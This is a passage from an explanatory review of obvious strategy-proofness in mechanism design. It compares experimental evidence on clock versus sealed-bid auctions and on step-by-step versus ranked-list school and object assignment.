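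Li calls the formats that remain *personal-clock auctions*. Each participant chooses between a fixed option, such as leaving with nothing, and an option whose price keeps getting worse for her. Prices can differ between participants, move in uneven steps, and depend on what others do. The organiser can choose how much to tell participants about their rivals, but must let each participant leave whenever her price worsens. Li reports that the ascending auction is the only obviously strategy-proof format that gives the object to the bidder who values it most and charges only the winner.

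Li corrected an error in the published theorem in 2019. Where a participant has several ways to stay in, the original version required one of these actions to guarantee that she ends up in the allocation. In the counterexample, a bidder first reports whether her value is exactly 1. If she says yes, she wins at a price of 1 only if the other bidder reports a value below 1. If she says no, she then reports whether her value is above or below 1, and wins at a price of 1 if she says above. This mechanism is obviously strategy-proof, but the bidder can guarantee a win only by giving two answers, "no" and then "above". The corrected theorem therefore requires a sequence of actions that guarantees a win. The correction admits some additional game forms but no new allocation rules, so it doesn't affect the case for clocks.

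Without money the theory is less helpful to designers, because some well-known matching rules have no obviously strategy-proof version at all.

### Planning one's own moves

Under obvious dominance, a participant doesn't have to reason about others' moves, but she still has to plan her own. In the table above, staying at 20 is safe only because the bidder intends to leave at 50. Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, consider a participant who can plan only her next k moves. Her plan passes their test if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of acting differently now. These outcomes allow for any move at the points she has not planned for, including her own.

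If k is infinite, the test is equivalent to obvious dominance. If k is 0, she plans only her current choice, and Pycia and Troyan use the term *strongly obviously dominant* for a strategy that passes. Choosing one's favourite from a menu passes, as does accepting or refusing a posted price, but the clock auction usually doesn't. If the price is 20 and a bidder with a value of 50 can't plan her later choices, she might stay in, win at 70 and lose 20. Leaving doesn't pass either, because she might have won at 20 and earned 30.

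Planning one step ahead is enough to solve this. At 20 she can plan to stay now and leave at the next price. She then either wins at 20, earning 30, or leaves with nothing, so she can't do worse than by leaving now. At the next price she postpones her exit again, and so on until the price reaches her value. Each plan contradicts the one before it, but together they produce the dominant strategy. Pycia and Troyan call mechanisms that people can play in this way *one-step simple*, and prove that every personal-clock auction is one-step simple. Experiments on single-object auctions therefore can't show whether people need this stricter kind of simplicity.

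The distinction matters more when there is no money. In an example by Pycia and Troyan, two people divide 100 objects by taking turns claiming an offered object or passing. One of them likes object 100 best and object 1 second best, and she is offered object 1 first. Passing is obviously dominant, because she can guarantee herself something at least as good later. But she may not be offered either object until much later in the game, and to see that passing is safe she must reason backwards through many of her own future choices. One-step simplicity rules out this game but still allows people to pick objects in turn.

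### Separating some cases, and counting the rest

Li's test assumes that people can't separate any of the cases they face, while ordinary dominance assumes they can separate all of them. Linchen Zhang describes an intermediate standard proposed by Luyao Zhang and Dan Levin. Luyao Zhang and Levin partition the possible cases into groups and, within each group, compare the worst outcome of one strategy with the best outcome of the other. Their standard is equivalent to obvious dominance when a single group contains every case, and to ordinary dominance when each case has its own group.

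For the sealed bidder choosing between 50 and 60, the natural groups are highest rival bids below 50, between 50 and 60, and above 60. This partition works for the two higher groups, where bidding 50 earns 0 and bidding 60 never earns more. It fails for the lowest group, even though the two bids always earn the same there, because the test compares the worst result of bidding 50 with the best result of bidding 60. Bidding 50 earns 1 against a rival bid of 49, while bidding 60 earns 50 against a rival bid of 0. For bidding 50 to pass the test, she would have to treat each price below 50 as a separate case. She wouldn't need to if she could reason that her bid doesn't affect the price she pays, but she can't use that reasoning in a worst-against-best comparison.

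In *A Measure of Complexity for Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Nagel and Saitto replace the yes-or-no classification by ranking all mechanisms by how much contingent reasoning they require. As Zhang explains the measure, they first merge successive decisions by the same person if she learns nothing relevant to her payoff in between. Then, at each decision, they remove any action whose best payoff is no higher than the worst payoff of another remaining action, and count the actions left. A mechanism's complexity is the largest count across all participants, preferences and decisions.

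In a sealed-bid auction, this procedure removes only bids that can't win, because any other bid might win at a price of 0 and so has a high best payoff. The count is therefore close to the number of permitted bids. Bidders in Li's sealed-bid auction could choose any multiple of 25 cents from $0 to $150, which gives 601 possible bids. Restricting them to whole dollars would cut the number to 151 and make the auction much simpler by this measure. It is far from clear that people would find it much easier, since the reason for bidding one's value would be the same.

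The ranking agrees with obvious and strong obvious strategy-proofness where those apply, and it also compares mechanisms that fail both. For example, Nagel and Saitto find that when several identical units are for sale, a clock auction designed by the economist Lawrence Ausubel is the simplest way to produce the outcome of the standard sealed-bid generalisation of the second-price auction.

### Chess, Sudoku and a number game

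Some games with obviously dominant strategies are very hard. Suppose White can force a win from some position in chess. The worst outcome of the winning strategy is a win, and no other strategy can do better, so the winning strategy is obviously dominant. Yet, as Li acknowledges, players often miss forced wins that computers have found. Pycia and Troyan exclude chess by assuming a limit on how far ahead people can plan, since a winning strategy may depend on many later moves.

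Their limit doesn't explain the difficulty of Zhang's example, a Sudoku puzzle that pays a prize only for the correct solution. The solver makes one choice, a complete grid, and no other player or chance event affects the result. The correct grid earns the prize for certain and every other grid earns nothing, so submitting the correct one is strongly obviously dominant. By Nagel and Saitto's measure, the puzzle has a complexity of 1, the lowest possible. Sudoku is hard because the solver has to find the right grid among a huge number of wrong ones.

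Both examples show that obvious dominance isn't enough to make a game easy. But Li's theorem describes someone who already knows what each plan can lead to, and working this out is the hard part of chess and Sudoku. Listing the possible results of each choice is much easier in a single-object auction or a serial dictatorship with four prizes. The counterexamples are therefore a reason for caution about extending the theory to complicated mechanisms, but they only slightly weaken its account of the simple ones Li tested.

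The opposite kind of counterexample is more troubling for that account. In Zhang's *pick-a-number game*, two players each choose a whole number from 0 to K. Each receives her own number plus λ times the other's, where λ is greater than K. Suppose K is 10 and λ is 20. A player who raises her number by 1 always earns exactly 1 more, so she should choose 10. But choosing 10 earns only 10 if the other player chooses 0, while choosing 0 earns 200 if the other chooses 10. The dominant choice therefore fails Li's test. All 11 numbers survive Nagel and Saitto's procedure, so it assigns the game the highest complexity possible for a choice among 11 actions.

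Zhang proves that when λ is greater than K, no strategy-proof sequential version with the same outcomes is obviously strategy-proof. When λ is 1, an obviously strategy-proof version does exist. In it, the players take turns raising their numbers by 1, and a player who stops can't start again. The reason to choose the highest number is the same in both cases, so the classification depends on a difference that hardly seems to affect how hard the decision is.

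Zhang offers no experimental data on this game, so its simplicity is a matter of judgement. But few people would need to consider the other player's choices one by one to see that adding 1 to their own number always raises their payoff by 1. If so, people can sometimes recognise a dominant strategy from the difference between two options, even when the strategy fails the worst-against-best test. Bidders in sealed-bid auctions could in principle reason in a similar way, and the theory doesn't explain why they so often fail to.

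### What the theory predicts and what it leaves open

Obvious dominance and its refinements make several predictions that experimenters can test:

- People should follow the dominant strategy more often in an obviously strategy-proof version of a rule than in a version that is only strategy-proof, even if they have never seen the rule before. Li's results for auctions and serial dictatorships fit this.
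- Clocks that hide rivals' exits should produce the gain too, because they are also obviously strategy-proof. Showing people a rising price after they have committed to a sealed bid should not help, because they still make only one decision and face every possible rival bid when they make it.
- Replacing human rivals with random bids from a computer should not make sealed bidding easy, because the test treats chance and other people alike. Revealing the highest rival bid in advance should make it easy, because only one case would be left to consider.
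- Among obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, people should make more mistakes when they have to plan more of their own moves. By Pycia and Troyan's standards, a posted price should be easier than a clock auction, and a clock auction easier than the game with 100 objects.

The theory leaves other questions open:

- It doesn't predict the direction or size of errors. A bidder who confuses the second-price auction with a third-price auction should bid too high. But she also can't distinguish it from an auction in which the price usually ends up just below the winner's own bid, and there she should bid too low.
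- It has no account of learning. The definition is the same in every round, so it can't explain why clock bidders soon learned to bid their values while sealed bidders did not, or say what feedback would help.
- It doesn't say how large the benefit should be, or guarantee that better decisions lead to better allocations. Brown and colleagues found no improvement in outcomes from an obviously strategy-proof version of the uniform rule.
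- It offers no guidance on sequential mechanisms that have no dominant strategy. Nagel and Saitto (2025), in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, point out that preserving dominance often means hiding most of what others have done, although experiments suggest that showing it can make behaviour more predictable. They propose a weaker standard, which requires a strategy that would be dominant if the others acted as though they could not react to what they see.

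## Assigning objects and school places: submitted lists against step-by-step choice

School boards and universities usually assign places without charging for them, and they ask applicants for ranked lists instead of bids. Among the best-known rules for turning such lists into an assignment are deferred acceptance and *top trading cycles*. Both use *priorities*, which rank the students at each school, for example by exam grade. Suppose that three schools have one place each, with these preferences and priorities:

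| Student | Order of preference | School | Order of priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X, Y, Z | X | Cleo, Ben, Ana |
| Ben | X, Z, Y | Y | Ana, Cleo, Ben |
| Cleo | Y, X, Z | Z | Ben, Ana, Cleo |

Under deferred acceptance, Ana and Ben first apply to X, and Cleo applies to Y. X tentatively accepts Ben, who has higher priority there, and rejects Ana. Ana then applies to Y, which accepts her and drops Cleo. Cleo applies to X, which accepts her and drops Ben, and Ben ends up at Z. The result is *stable*, meaning that nobody prefers a school that has a free place or has admitted someone with lower priority. For example, Ana would rather be at X, but Cleo has higher priority there.

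Ana's case also shows why students have no reason to avoid popular schools. X rejects her, and Cleo already has a place at Y when Ana applies there. But Cleo's place is only provisional, so Ana still gets into Y.

Top trading cycles treats the highest priority at a school as a claim that its holder can trade. The computer draws an arrow from each student to her favourite school, and from each school to the student with the highest priority there. It then looks for closed loops. Here the arrows run from Ana to X, from X to Cleo, from Cleo to Y, and from Y back to Ana, so Ana gets X and Cleo gets Y. They leave, the computer draws new arrows for whoever remains, and Ben gets Z. Ana and Cleo are both better off than under deferred acceptance, and Ben is no worse off. But this assignment isn't stable, because Ben has a higher priority at X than Ana.

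Truthful ranking is a dominant strategy here because a student loses nothing by trying for her favourite school first. If she could get another school now by pointing to it, a chain of arrows already leads from that school to her. No one in the chain can be assigned until her arrow closes a loop, so she can still get that school if her favourite goes to someone else.

### Misreporting on lists

Many people submit untruthful lists under both deferred acceptance and top trading cycles. *Static versus dynamic deferred acceptance in school choice* (Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz, 2019) reports that 64 percent of subjects were truthful under deferred acceptance in a 2006 experiment by Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez, and cites later experiments with rates between 44 and 82 percent. For top trading cycles, Bó and Hakimov cite a rate of 46 percent from the 2006 experiment and rates between 30 and 85 percent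 from later ones. The 85 percent comes from an experiment in which subjects had to rank only three schools.

Longer lists generally produce more misreports. In one experiment on deferred acceptance, cited in *Iterative versus standard deferred acceptance* (Bó and Hakimov, 2016), 75 percent of subjects reported truthfully in late rounds with four schools and 45 percent with six. Part of such a drop is mechanical, because a longer list offers more ways to misreport.

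Applicants also misreport outside the laboratory. Alex Rees-Jones found that around 17 percent of participants in the US scheme that matches new doctors to hospitals misreported their preferences, and that around 5 percent said they did so strategically.

### Four prizes, ranked or picked

The cleanest comparison between lists and step-by-step choice uses the simplest rule, serial dictatorship. After the auctions, Li kept the same groups of four and randomly assigned 18 groups to submit lists and 18 to pick in turn, each for ten rounds. The computer drew four different prizes from six amounts between $0 and $1.25 and showed them to everyone. It also gave each subject a priority score from 1 to 10, with the highest score going first.

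When subjects submitted lists, 36 percent of games ended with someone receiving a prize that dominant play would not have given them, compared with 7 percent when subjects picked in turn. The table breaks these figures down and adds a second experiment, in which 404 new subjects played a single round for prizes twelve times as large.

| Share of games with the wrong allocation | Lists | Picking in turn |
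|---|---|---|
| Small prizes, rounds 1–5 | 43% | 8% |
| Small prizes, rounds 6–10 | 29% | 7% |
| Large prizes, one round | 40% | 8% |

The improvement with lists between early and late rounds could be due to chance. Low stakes are unlikely to explain the errors, since in the large-prize experiment the top prize could be $15 and a wrong list cost the subject $2.30 on average. Subjects in that experiment also met only once, which rules out effects of repeated play.

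Generosity and spite are also unlikely explanations. An auction bidder who dislikes seeing others profit can raise the price the winner pays. In this game the same four people always share the same four prizes, so a wrong list only moves money from one subject to another. Li argues that a theory of social preferences would normally predict different behaviour in auctions and in this game, but the gap between formats appeared in both.

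The most common mistake, swapping the top two prizes, accounted for 18 percent of wrong lists in the ten-round games and 30 percent in the one-round games. Random choice among the 23 wrong orders would have produced each one about 4 percent of the time. The swap might appeal to a subject with a low score who expects the best prize to be gone and doesn't want to waste the top of her list on it, or to a loss-averse subject who wants to avoid disappointment. But most wrong lists had some other order, so no single idea about how to gain an advantage under the rule can account for them.

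People are also used to taking the largest amount on offer, an advantage of picking that has little to do with game theory. Li's unfamiliar plus-X auction partly addressed the objection that people do better in formats they already know, but the serial dictatorship has no such check. Picking in turn also shows people what is left and means they don't have to rank prizes they won't get. The result is therefore very strong evidence that picking in turn works, but weaker evidence about the reason.

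### Rules with no obviously strategy-proof version

Organisers can't always copy this solution. Li proved that with three or more participants, top trading cycles has no obviously strategy-proof version.

Suppose three people own objects A, B and C. Each would rather have either of the other objects than her own, and the organiser knows everything except which of the two she prefers. He has to ask someone first, so suppose he asks the owner of A, who likes B best. If she tells the truth, the owners of B and C may turn out to want each other's objects, leaving her with A. If she says she prefers C, the owner of C may turn out to want A, and she will get C. The worst outcome of telling the truth is therefore worse than the best outcome of lying. The same is true whoever he asks first, so no first question avoids the problem.

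The lie would not have helped her. If the owners of B and C want to trade with each other, she keeps A whatever she says. But to see this she has to consider that case separately, which obvious dominance assumes she can't do.

Deferred acceptance has a similar problem. Li cites a result by Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski that it has no obviously strategy-proof version for some school priorities.

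Top trading cycles does have an obviously strategy-proof version when the priorities are simple enough to be *acyclic*. In Bó and Hakimov's experiment, this meant that at most two people could hold all the top priorities at any time. The argument above requires three owners, so it doesn't apply.

The experiments are only partly comparable. Choosing step by step makes the dominant strategy obvious in a serial dictatorship but leaves no dominant strategy in the usual versions of deferred acceptance. To test an obviously strategy-proof version of top trading cycles, experimenters have to choose priorities that may also make the list version easier.

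### Picking an object before knowing whether one can keep it

Bó and Hakimov conjectured that people in Li's experiment did better with the step-by-step version because they find it easier to pick something they want than to rank everything, not because its truthful strategy was obviously dominant. If so, a step-by-step version should help even when it lacks obvious dominance.

They tested this with *pick-an-object* mechanisms, which work like the step-by-step version of deferred acceptance: a participant who can't keep her choice picks again from a smaller menu. They compared three formats, each with different subjects:

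- In the list format, subjects ranked all the objects and a computer did the rest.
- In the pick-an-object format, everyone first picked at the same time. Under top trading cycles, the computer carried out any trades these picks allowed, and subjects whose object had gone picked again. Under serial dictatorship, the subject with the highest score kept her pick, anyone else who had picked that object chose again, and the computer moved on to the next-highest score.
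- In the obviously strategy-proof format, subjects in the serial dictatorship picked in turn. Under top trading cycles, the computer asked each subject with the top priority at an object whether it was her favourite. If she said yes, she took it and left. If all such subjects said no to everything they held, each named the object she wanted from the others, and the computer carried out the trades.

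The experiment took place in Berlin with 296 students in fixed groups of eight. Each group assigned eight objects in each of 21 rounds, with new preferences every time. A subject's favourite object was worth €22, her second €19, and so on down to €1, and the experimenters paid subjects for one randomly chosen round. Preferences overlapped, so subjects often competed for the same objects, but each subject knew only her own preferences.

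The first 14 rounds used top trading cycles, and everyone could see the priorities. In the list and pick-an-object formats, the priorities were cyclic for the first seven rounds and acyclic for the next seven. In the obviously strategy-proof format, they were acyclic in all 14 rounds. The last seven rounds used serial dictatorship.

| Share of truthful play | List | Pick-an-object | Obviously strategy-proof |
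|---|---|---|---|
| Top trading cycles, cyclic priorities | 35% | 55% | does not exist |
| Top trading cycles, acyclic priorities | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| Serial dictatorship | 72% | 75% | 98% |

The first row supports the conjecture. Truthful play was 20 percentage points higher in the step-by-step version, even though that version is not obviously strategy-proof. A list counted as truthful only if it ranked all eight objects correctly, but the difference remained when Bó and Hakimov ignored mistakes below the object a subject received. Under acyclic priorities, the difference between lists and picking was smaller, and the same correction made it statistically insignificant.

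The serial dictatorship results count against the conjecture because they show that picking from a menu isn't enough on its own to produce near-perfect play. Subjects in both step-by-step formats picked from menus, but only those who picked in turn did much better than subjects with lists. The difference between 72 and 75 percent is well within the range of chance. In the pick-an-object version, a subject with a low score might choose an object, lose it, choose again and lose that too, whereas in the turn-taking version she chose once from the objects still available.

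Obvious dominance is also not always enough to make people choose truthfully. In the obviously strategy-proof format of top trading cycles, subjects who already had top priority at their favourite remaining object and only had to say yes were truthful 93 percent of the time. Subjects who had to turn down everything they held and wait for a trade were truthful only 56 percent of the time, which was no better than with lists and significantly worse than in the pick-an-object format.

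A subject can safely say no because she keeps her claim to an object while she waits. To see this, she has to think ahead about her own later choices. Bó and Hakimov take this difficulty from Pycia and Troyan's theory, and their result is good evidence for it. But the size of the gap may overstate the effect of foresight, because subjects who had to wait also had to get more answers right. They had to refuse every object they held and then name the correct one.

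The order of the rounds favoured the obviously strategy-proof format. Subjects in that format practised on acyclic priorities for 14 rounds, while the others spent half that time on the harder cyclic ones. Bó and Hakimov acknowledge this bias, but it probably doesn't explain the 98 percent in the serial dictatorship, because another experiment that used only this format found a similar rate.

The share of truthful lists rose from 35 to 56 percent when the priorities became acyclic. Practice might have contributed, but Bó and Hakimov found a jump between the seventh and eighth rounds and no significant trend within the list or pick-an-object formats. An obviously strategy-proof version is therefore available mainly where people already do better with lists, and the 77 percent it achieved is weak evidence of how people would cope with harder priorities.

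### Better play without better objects

More truthful play did not bring subjects better objects on average. In the table below, an average place of 1 would mean everyone got their favourite, and each place lower earns a subject €3 less. The "predicted assignment" is the result if all eight subjects are truthful.

| Rule and measure | List | Pick-an-object | Obviously strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
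| Cyclic trading: average place | 2.87 | 2.58 | – |
| Cyclic trading: predicted assignment | 6% | 6% | – |
| Acyclic trading: average place | 2.43 | 2.19 | 2.34 |
| Acyclic trading: predicted assignment | 23% | 26% | 13% |
| Serial dictatorship: average place | 2.49 | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| Serial dictatorship: predicted assignment | 38% | 50% | 83% |

Subjects got significantly better objects with pick-an-object than with lists under all three sets of conditions. They never got better objects with the obviously strategy-proof format than with pick-an-object, even in the serial dictatorship, where the obviously strategy-proof format had the higher rate of truthful play (98 percent against 75).

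One reason is that mistakes have little effect on the average. If someone passes over the best object left, the next person can take it. In Li's serial dictatorship, the average prize was the same however badly people played, because the group always received the same four amounts. Bó and Hakimov's subjects had different preferences, so some mistakes reduced the average, but much of what one person lost still went to another.

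The other reason is that many wrong lists lose the subject nothing, while a wrong pick made in turn always loses her something. In the pick-an-object format, too, a subject who skips her favourite loses nothing if someone with a higher score would have taken it anyway. On average, an untruthful subject in the serial dictatorship lost €2.53 with a list, €1.55 in the pick-an-object format and €6.01 when picking in turn.

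If eight people each play truthfully 98 percent of the time, independently of one another, all eight do so about 85 percent of the time. The turn-taking groups reached the predicted assignment in 83 percent of rounds. For the obviously strategy-proof version of top trading cycles, the same calculation with a truthful rate of 77 percent gives 12 percent, close to the 13 percent observed. Nearly every mistake in these two formats therefore seems to have changed the assignment. With lists in the serial dictatorship, a truthful rate of 72 percent would give only 7 percent, but groups reached the predicted assignment 38 percent of the time, so most of their untruthful lists must have left the assignment unchanged.

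This explains how the obviously strategy-proof version of top trading cycles could have the most truthful play but produce the predicted assignments least often: people made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes affected the assignments more. In a 2026 review of the wider evidence, Zhang also judges that obvious strategy-proofness on balance helps people find their dominant strategies, but that in some settings this doesn't improve the outcomes. An organiser who wants to know people's true preferences should therefore look at how often they play truthfully, while one who wants to give them good objects should look at the assignments.

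### Applying to one school at a time

When students apply step by step under deferred acceptance, they learn after each round whether a school has held or rejected them. Others can therefore react to the timing of events, so a student may have a reason to be untruthful that she wouldn't have if she submitted a list.

In the market with Ana, Ben and Cleo, truthful play leaves Ben at Z. He applies to X in round 1, Y drops Cleo in round 2, and Cleo takes his place at X in round 3. Now suppose that Cleo skips X and applies to Z if Y drops her after round 2. Ben then does better by applying first to Y, which rejects him in favour of Cleo. He applies to X in round 2 and displaces Ana, who displaces Cleo from Y in round 3. Cleo goes to Z, and Ben keeps X. Cleo's behaviour is odd, but because it is possible, truthful play is not dominant.

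Theory therefore gives no reason to expect people to play better with step-by-step choice than with lists. Klijn and colleagues tested this in Valencia with 48 subjects in each format, who played the role of students in groups of four. Each group faced four different markets, six times each. Every market had four schools with one place each. Everyone could see all the preferences and priorities. A subject earned between €12 and €24 depending on her school, or €7 if she had none.

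Overall, 47 percent of subjects submitted truthful lists, and 55 percent behaved truthfully when they applied step by step. These figures measure different things, because a student whose first application succeeds reveals only one choice and counts as truthful whatever she would have done next, while a student who submits a list has to rank all four schools correctly. Klijn and colleagues therefore also counted lists as truthful if they were correct down to a certain school, either the worst or the best that the student could get in any stable assignment.

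| Market | Full list | List down to worst stable school | List down to best stable school | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 51% | 52% |
| 2 | 49% | 55% | 62% | 63% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | 64% | 63% |
| 4 | 52% | 55% | 55% | 43% |

On the more lenient count, the advantage of applying step by step disappears in the first three markets. In the fourth, where all students had the same preferences, people who submitted lists were more truthful on every count. This experiment is therefore only weak evidence that applying step by step makes people more truthful.

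Outcomes were somewhat better with step-by-step choice. Groups reached a stable assignment 64 percent of the time with lists and 77 percent of the time step by step. Market by market, this difference was significant only in the fourth, even though truthful play was lower there. A likely explanation is that students skipped schools that would have rejected them anyway. Average earnings were €19.47 with lists and €20.07 step by step, with significant gains in the first two markets.

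Klijn and colleagues also reversed the roles, so that schools made offers and students chose among them. Submitting a truthful list is not a dominant strategy for students here. They can sometimes do better by leaving out their least preferred schools, but they have no reason to misorder the rest. When submitting lists, 51 percent of subjects kept to the true order and left out only schools from the bottom, if any. When responding to actual offers, 97 percent behaved consistently with such a strategy. Subjects were also choosier when responding to offers. They included their least preferred school on 60 percent of lists, but accepted it only 27 percent of the time when it was their only offer.

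Stable assignments rose from 69 to 90 percent, the highest share of the four formats. Again, step-by-step choices reveal less than a full list. But as in the serial dictatorship, people did very well when they chose between things they could actually have, this time with no dominant strategy.

### Larger markets and published cut-offs

Bó and Hakimov found larger gains from applying step by step in an experiment with eight students and eight universities. Their 288 subjects in Berlin played 20 rounds, with new preferences and exam grades each time. Subjects saw everyone's preferences but only their own grades, which determined their priorities. One step-by-step format told them only whether a university had held or rejected their application. The other also published *cut-offs*, the lowest grade among the applicants each full university was holding, and let subjects apply only where their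 own grade was high enough. This second format resembles admissions systems in Brazil and Inner Mongolia.

| Measure | Rounds | List | Step by step | Step by step with cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful play | 1–10 | 41% | 54% | 59% |
| Truthful play | 11–20 | 55% | 74% | 82% |
| Stable assignment | 1–10 | 27% | 53% | 54% |
| Stable assignment | 11–20 | 48% | 68% | 77% |

The truthfulness figures have the same bias as Klijn and colleagues' basic measure, and it is probably more severe with eight universities. The stability figures avoid this bias because the test is the same for every format. Over all 20 rounds, the share of stable assignments was 37 percent with lists, 60 percent with step-by-step choice without cut-offs, and 65 percent with step-by-step choice with cut-offs. Average earnings with lists were already 98 percent of what truthful play would have produced, compared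 with 99 percent in both other formats.

Bó and Hakimov suggest that their gains were larger than those in Valencia because longer lists leave more room for improvement, and because students in a larger market make more applications and so see more of how the procedure works. Their subjects were also uncertain about others' priorities, while those in Valencia had complete information. The experiments differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

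In the format with cut-offs, the most common error was to skip one's favourite university in the first round, before any cut-offs were available. Subjects with low grades were more likely to misreport in all three formats, which suggests that they avoided universities where they expected a rejection. Once subjects had seen the cut-offs, they increasingly chose the best university open to them, and from the fourth application on they almost always did. Without cut-offs, errors stayed about as common from one application to the next. Cut-offs also shorten the menu, which makes a correct choice more likely by chance, but the difference remained after Bó and Hakimov accounted for this.

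Before the first round, subjects could earn €2 by working out an assignment by hand under the rules of their own format. Those who succeeded were later 13 percentage points more likely to play truthfully in the format with cut-offs, and 16 points more likely in the one without. Among subjects who submitted lists, success made no detectable difference. Evidently, people could follow every step the computer would take with their list and still not see that a truthful list was best.

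## Changing one feature of the auction at a time

Replacing sealed bids with a rising clock changes several things at once, any of which could explain why people bid better. The same is true of replacing lists with step-by-step choice, but the changes are easier to separate in auctions, because a clock that hides rivals' exits gives bidders the same strategic options as a sealed bid.

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021), in *Obviousness around the clock*, designed three auctions that lie between the two formats Li had compared. They ran all five in Berlin in late 2017 with 340 subjects. Each subject took part in only one format, with 64 to 72 subjects per format. They reused Li's random draws and screens and translated his instructions. As in his experiment, subjects in groups of four played ten standard auctions and then ten plus-X auctions, and their earnings depended on all 20.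 Payments averaged €24. Subjects had no worked examples in the instructions and no practice rounds.

| Format | How people bid | What they see of the auction | Obviously strategy-proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sealed bid | One bid each, at the start | Only the results | No |
| Sealed bid with blind replay | One bid each, at the start | After bidding, a rising price | No |
| Sealed bid with full replay | One bid each, at the start | After bidding, a rising price and the number of bidders still in | No |
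| Blind live clock | Stay or quit at each price | While bidding, a rising price | Yes |
| Full live clock | Stay or quit at each price | While bidding, a rising price and the number of bidders still in | Yes |

In the replay formats, a subject with a value of 50 might bid 60. Her screen then shows a price rising from a low start, and the computer takes her out at 60 unless the auction ends earlier. She cannot change her bid as she watches, even when the price passes 50, so strategically this is still a sealed-bid auction.

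For Li's theory, the important comparison is between the blind replay and the blind live clock. Both show a rising price, hide exits, and have the same reduced normal form. But only the live clock lets people decide price by price, which makes bidding one's value obviously dominant.

### How much each change contributes

In the two formats taken from Li, people behaved almost exactly as his subjects had. To compare all five formats, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch measured how far losing bids were from the bidders' values. They treated any sealed bid below the clock's starting price as equal to that price, so sealed bidders could not look worse just because they had more room to underbid. The table divides the gap between the plain sealed bid and the full live clock, using all auctions after the third round.

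| Change | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|
| Adding a blind replay to the sealed bid | About 50% |
| Letting people bid live on the blind clock | 12% |
| Showing exits while they bid | Almost 40% |

The 12 percent for live bidding was not statistically significant, although live bidding is the only step in the table that makes the auction obviously strategy-proof. The largest improvement came from the replay, which should not have helped according to the theory.

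How much of the gap each feature explains depends on the order in which the features are changed. Showing exits in the replay raised the share of the gap closed from about 50 to about 75 percent, which leaves about 25 percent for the move from the full replay to the full live clock. The blind live clock closed about 62 percent. Live bidding therefore seems to help about twice as much when people can see exits, although it makes the dominant strategy obvious in both cases. The full replay, which is only strategy-proof, did at least as well as the blind live clock, which is obviously strategy-proof.

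Replays probably didn't help just by giving people more time. A round took around three minutes with a replay and two and a half without one, and subjects who took longer to choose a sealed bid didn't bid any closer to their values.

With practice, the formats converged. By rounds 7 to 10, errors with the full replay no longer differed significantly from those on the full live clock. The same was true of the blind live clock by the start of the plus-X auctions. In the last four plus-X auctions, no format differed significantly from the full live clock, though the difference for the plain sealed bid was close to significant (p = 0.064). In Li's data, the difference between sealed bids and the clock was still significant at the end.

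### What a replay teaches

At first, people in all five formats tended to bid far too low. Li's early prices were also too low on average, but chance could explain the shortfall. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch list eleven earlier experiments in which bidders in sealed-bid auctions started low, so the pattern is probably real. They suspect it was especially strong in their experiment because they ran no practice rounds.

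In the plain sealed-bid auctions, people then raised their bids above their values. Eventually about 40 percent of bids were more than €1 too high, compared with less than 20 percent in every other format. By the tenth round, overbidding was three times as common as underbidding in the plain sealed bid, whereas underbidding was about twice as common as overbidding with the blind replay. The average size of the errors no longer differed significantly between these two formats, so a measure that ignored direction would not have shown this difference.

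The replay gave subjects hardly any new information. After every auction, subjects in all formats saw the bids or exit prices, their own profit and the winner's profit. Subjects in sealed-bid auctions could have used this to work out how a clock auction would have gone.

A replay may instead make mistakes harder to overlook. Suppose a bidder with a value of 50 bids 60 and a rival bids 65. The results list shows that she lost the auction and earned nothing, as she would have with a bid of 50. In the replay, she watches the price climb from 50 to 60 while she is still in and might win at a loss, so she has a chance to notice her mistake even though it cost her nothing. If she had bid 40, she would have watched the computer take her out while the price was still 10 below her value. In ordinary sealed-bid auctions, most overbids don't lose the bidder any money, so a replay could make a large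 difference to what people learn.

In the first round, bids in the three sealed-bid formats were indistinguishable, although the instructions for two of them described the clock replay that would follow. Presentation helped only after people had watched the clock run. By contrast, in a 1994 experiment with much simpler games, Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson found that presenting a simultaneous game as if it were sequential made one player much more likely to choose a dominant strategy.

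### The best case for obviousness

Obvious dominance explains the very first auction much better. Errors averaged between €12 and €15 in the three sealed-bid formats and between €6 and €10 in the two live ones. The theory predicts this difference, and bidders had not yet seen feedback from an earlier round. The two live clocks also did about equally well, as they should if exits are irrelevant.

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch think that people may have been more familiar with live auctions. They point out that a little experience made up the difference. By the second round, errors in both replay formats were smaller than live bidders' errors in the first round, and by the third round, errors in the plain sealed-bid format had fallen to about that level too.

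The plus-X auctions don't settle the matter, because the subjects had just played ten auctions in the same format. Live bidding had no advantage even in the first plus-X auction, which would count against obvious dominance if the subjects had been new to the task. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch accept that this design, which they copied from Li, is poorly suited to testing familiarity.

The clock's starting price might also have helped live bidders, because it gave them a hint about their rivals' values before they decided anything. Replay bidders saw the same price only after bidding.

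Over the ten standard rounds, live bidding reduced the average error by €2.81 when exits were hidden and by €3.71 when they were visible. Both differences were significant. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch attribute most of this reduction to a head start, because a live bidder sees a clock while making her first decision and a replay bidder sees one only afterwards. They therefore compared each round of a replay format with the previous round of the matching live format.

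After this adjustment, live bidding on the blind clock reduced the error by only €0.71, which was no longer significant. With visible exits, the reduction was €1.22 and still significant. In the pooled comparisons, a lag of two rounds removed the difference.

The estimate of €0.71 has a standard error of €0.72, so the data are compatible with anything from a small increase in errors to a reduction of about €2. In Li's last five rounds, the whole gap between formats was about $3.40 on a similar measure. Live bidding is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap once people have some practice, but it could still contribute moderately.

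Making the adjustment also means conceding a good deal to the theory, because live bidders should be ahead at the start if they can recognise the right choice while they are making it. The extra round also gives a replay bidder another decision and another set of results, as well as another look at a clock.

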